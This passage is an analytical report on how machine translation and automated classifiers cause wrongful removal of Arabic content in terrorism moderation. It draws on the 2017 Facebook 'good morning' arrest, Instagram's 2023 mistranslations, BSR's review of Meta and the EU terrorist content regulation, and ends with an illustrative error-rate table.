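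Supporters of militant groups also tend to post repeatedly, and a reviewer can judge an account from its profile and a few posts. One person could have reviewed the 158 accounts that McCafferty found on Facebook in 2026 in a few hours. Ranking whole accounts would therefore save far more time for terrorist content than for hate speech, which often comes from people who post it once.

Platforms probably also give terrorism a higher priority than hate speech. In the EU they must comply with terrorism removal orders within an hour, and the largest platforms drove most Islamic State supporters away after 2016. Twitter's treatment of scams and adult content shows that a platform can remove large amounts of material in Arabic and Turkish when it chooses to. The low removal of hate speech is therefore weak evidence about how platforms treat terrorism, although the videos and accounts that ISD and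 McCafferty found on Facebook suggest that terrorist content has also become a lower priority.

At ten terrorist posts per million, a random sample of 540,000 tweets would contain about five, too few to measure anything, so repeating the audit with a different label would not settle the question. Researchers would have to take extra samples from the posts that classifiers rank highest and from accounts linked to known supporters, then weight the results to represent the whole platform. They would also need speakers of each language to label the posts, and a complete record of a day's traffic like the one Twitter allowed researchers to collect in 2022.

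## Translation errors and wrongful enforcement

Software that searches for a few terrorist posts among millions also flags many harmless ones, and reviewers are supposed to catch those mistakes. A reviewer who can read only a machine translation may miss them, and a bad translation can itself make a harmless post look threatening. Ordinary speakers of the language then lose posts or accounts, and in one case a person spent several hours in custody.

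### A greeting that police read as a threat

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself smiling beside a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement in the West Bank where he worked. The Arabic caption wished people a good morning. According to Gizmodo, Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

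Magid (2017) reports in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* that police arrested a Palestinian man on suspicion of incitement. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so officers read the post's picture and caption together as a plan for an attack. They discovered the mistake while questioning him and let him go. Police confirmed the mistaken arrest. According to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), they would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's account of the translation, which included the detail that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post.

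In the comments on the linguistics blog post *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (Language Log, 2017), readers tried to explain the mistranslation. The caption was a single word, apparently short for a colloquial wish that God give people a good morning. One reader found a rare dictionary sense of the verb, "to attack by morning". Others noticed that changing one letter gives "slaughter them", and that dropping one gives a word that can mean "hurt". These are outsiders' guesses, but most of them suggest that the software struggled because the caption was in everyday dialect and translation software learns mainly from formal text.

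One commenter put the same word into Google Translate and got "Become them", which was also wrong, but an officer who read it would have known that something was missing. Facebook's version was fluent and seemed to fit the photograph, though an Arabic speaker could have settled the question in seconds. Better software makes such errors rarer, but it also removes the awkward wording that used to alert readers to mistakes.

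### "Terrorist" in Instagram profiles

In October 2023, early in the war in Gaza, Instagram's translation feature added a reference to terrorists when it translated a user's profile. 404 Media, a technology news site, described a test by a TikTok user whose friend had noticed the problem. The test profile contained the English word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". When the user pressed "See translation", Instagram produced a sentence about Palestinian terrorists fighting for their freedom.

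The user then removed the flag and the word "Palestinian", and Instagram correctly translated the Arabic as "Thank God", so the phrase alone did not cause the error. The software had probably learned to associate "Palestinian" with "terrorist" from its training text and used that association to expand a very short input. After the user published the test, the wording of the translation changed, but the word "terrorists" stayed.

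A Meta spokesperson apologised and told Gizmodo that the company had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations". Six days after its first report, 404 Media noted that Meta had still not explained the cause. Users were able to find the fault only because Instagram showed them the translation. A system that translates text before classifying it would have sent the same sentence straight to an English classifier, which could reasonably have scored it as support for terrorism, and the profile's owner would never have seen the translation.

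### Arabic and Hebrew moderation in May 2021

Moderators also make serious mistakes in languages they can read. In May 2021, protests over evictions in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas, and Meta's caseload in Arabic and Hebrew rose to as much as ten times its usual level. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked for an independent study. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

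BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and missed more rule-breaking content in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers in the weeks before the crisis. BSR suggested that the Arabic classifiers made more errors on the Palestinian dialect and that posts went to reviewers who did not understand it. The classifiers had also learned from reviewers' decisions, so they probably repeated reviewers' mistakes. Nobody knew how much rule-breaking content each language contained, so BSR could not say what removal rate would have been right.

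Hebrew speakers had fewer posts wrongly removed partly because Meta did little moderation in Hebrew. A platform that uses translation to start moderating a neglected language will find more terrorist content in it, but will also start removing harmless posts by its speakers.

Meta counted wrongly removed posts as strikes, which reduced how many people saw a user's later posts, and the strikes stayed on the account if the user did not appeal. Breaking the rule on terrorist groups carried heavier penalties than inciting violence. Someone in Meta's outsourced operations also copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque from search results days after Israeli police had entered the mosque during prayers.

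BSR found unintentional bias but no intentional bias. The unintentional bias arose partly because Meta follows governments' lists of terrorist organisations, which concentrate on groups that identify as Muslim. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but called Meta's censorship of Palestinians deliberate.

In its final follow-up, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that describe things it was already doing before the review. The most relevant change came in November 2024, when Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends the post to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta expects fewer errors as a result but gives no error rates. It also stopped work on giving users more specific reasons for every strike, saying it already does so in the vast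 majority of cases and has higher priorities. Without a specific reason, a user is unlikely to guess that a reviewer misunderstood a word.

### The EU's rules on removing terrorist content

Since 2022 an EU regulation has let national authorities order a platform to remove terrorist content within one hour. The platform must comply before it can contest the order. After two orders in a year, an authority can declare the platform "exposed" to terrorist content and require it to take further measures. The regulation exempts journalism, education, art and research, but it covers the "glorification" of terrorist acts, a term that officials find hard to apply.

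*Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on interviews conducted between July 2024 and January 2025 with 62 people from the authorities that apply the regulation, platforms, universities and civil-society groups. FRA promised them anonymity because their work was confidential. Their accounts show where errors arise, but not how common they are.

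Many officials said they found some languages and dialects hard to assess, translation tools were of limited use, and they needed specialised translators. Arabic was their main example, because a phrase can mean different things in different dialects or lose its meaning out of context. Some officials had consulted experts on Islam to interpret references to the Qur'an. These opinions predate the large improvements in machine translation during 2025 and 2026, but better software would not supply the religious context.

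The way authorities use the regulation increases the risk for Arabic speakers and Muslims, because a group that faces most of the removal orders will also face most of the mistaken ones. FRA reports that about 84% of the orders sent through Europol's system by March 2025 concerned jihadist content and about 13% right-wing extremism. The threat explains some of this difference, since jihadists carried out 24 of the 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024, including the deadliest.

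According to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026), German federal police issued 245 removal orders in 2025 and received objections to six. All six objections succeeded, so at least 2.4% of the orders did not stand. The true error rate could be higher because few people object. The figures do not show how many of the six involved a foreign language.

The same police force sent platforms about 29,800 non-binding requests that year, roughly 120 for every formal order, and platforms complied with more than nine in ten. Some of these requests concerned crimes other than terrorism. The regulation's safeguards, such as the right to challenge a decision, do not apply to them.

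Platforms remove most terrorist content under their own rules, without being ordered to. FRA's interviewees said that outsourced moderators may have 10 to 20 seconds per post and a limit on how many doubtful cases they can pass to specialists. Platforms risk fines if they leave terrorist content up but face little legal risk if they remove too much, so a hurried moderator has good reason to choose removal.

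Appeals correct only some mistakes. Interviewees described platforms that sent appeals back to the person or software that had made the original decision. Some platforms reportedly close an appeal that nobody has handled within about 48 hours, without restoring the post. Suspending an account for terrorism can also lock its owner out of the appeal form. By the time of the study, nobody had challenged a removal order in court.

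FRA relied heavily on examples from Meta because the Oversight Board makes Meta's decisions unusually visible. Other companies may make as many errors or more.

### News reports, war-crimes evidence and religious phrases

People who write about terrorism for legitimate reasons are among those most exposed to wrongful removal. Interviewees told FRA that automated tools had led platforms to remove news reports and suspend accounts that discussed current events. A classifier that reacts to a group's name will flag a report on the Taliban government as readily as praise for it. BSR found that some journalists and academics lost their WhatsApp accounts in May 2021 after the company had correctly acted against groups linked to terrorist organisations. WhatsApp restored the accounts when it learned of the mistake.

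Human rights investigators archive footage of killings, some of it filmed by the perpetrators, so that courts can use it later. Hash matching can identify the footage but not whether a militant or an investigator uploaded it. A translated caption giving the date, place and victims might show a reviewer that the video is evidence, but no reviewer will see the caption if the platform has already deleted the video automatically. BSR recommended that Meta find ways to store removed material that could be useful to victims seeking justice.

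Religious phrases are easy to misjudge even when their literal translation is simple. The Oversight Board found that Meta's approach to the Arabic word *shaheed* ("martyr") restricted far too much legitimate speech. People in the Maghreb told Elswah and colleagues that Instagram seemed to hide comments containing "Allahu Akbar", which Muslims say in prayer and in joy. A researcher blamed a lack of oversight when Meta trained its classifiers.

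FRA cites migrants in Europe who adapt to such mistakes by avoiding certain subjects or altering their spelling so that software will not flag them. Altered spelling is harder to translate and can look like an extremist's attempt to evade detection, so it may expose harmless users to further errors.

### Comparing translation with the existing process

Supporters of machine translation can reply that moderators already misjudge posts without it. BSR's review supports them, because it traced none of Meta's errors in Arabic to translation. A fair assessment would compare machine translation with what would otherwise happen to the post, which differs by language.

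The table uses invented error rates to show how much the alternative matters. The example assumes that a classifier has flagged 10,000 posts, of which 100 are terrorist content, and that each reviewer misjudges harmless and terrorist posts at the same rate.

| Who decides | Error rate | Harmless posts removed | Terrorist posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer who speaks the dialect | 1% | 99 | 1 |
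| A reviewer who reads a machine translation | 3% | 297 | 3 |
| A reviewer who speaks a different dialect | 5% | 495 | 5 |
| Nobody, and the platform removes all flagged posts | – | 9,900 | 0 |
| Nobody, and the platform leaves all flagged posts up | – | 0 | 100 |

At these rates, translation protects users better than automatic removal or a reviewer from the wrong region. But on a platform that used to ignore the language, it adds 297 wrongful removals and 97 correct ones.

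The real error rates are unknown, and a reviewer from another Arab country may well do better than translation software. FRA found that platforms' reports on terrorist content do not break removals down by language, so outsiders cannot compare the two. A platform could compare them by having dialect speakers re-review a random sample of other reviewers' decisions, some made from translations and some from the original posts.

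The 2017 arrest fails this test whatever the rates are, because Israeli police relied on machine translation when they could have asked an Arabic speaker, which would have been better. A night-shift moderator with a Somali post and no Somali-speaking colleague has a much stronger case for relying on it.

### Why errors cost the two sides differently

A clumsy translation usually does propagandists little harm, because their readers know the subject and want the message. When a moderator acts on a bad translation, the harm falls on someone who did not choose the translation and may never see it, like the construction worker whose greeting Facebook mistranslated into Hebrew.

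Platforms also translate far more text, so they run into even very rare errors. Suppose that translation software turns one harmless post in a million into an apparent threat. An outlet that translates a hundred statements a year will almost certainly never make this error. A platform that translates 12 million Arabic posts a day, about as many as Twitter carried in 2022, will produce about 12 false threats a day, or more than 4,000 a year.

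Propagandists can learn about bad translations from their readers. Platforms get less feedback on wrongful removals, because readers can't see the removed posts and platform statistics don't capture people who stop posting. Platforms that judge their accuracy by successful appeals will therefore underestimate the harm, especially in languages whose speakers have given up on appealing.

Moderators who refuse to act on translations may leave terrorist posts online, which can also endanger people. They can instead rely on translation less as the consequences of an action grow. A machine translation is good enough for deciding which post a reviewer should read next, or whether to stop recommending a post for an hour. Before a platform closes an account or reports its owner to the police, someone who speaks the dialect should read the original. Few cases go that far, so even a small platform could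 pay an interpreter to check them.
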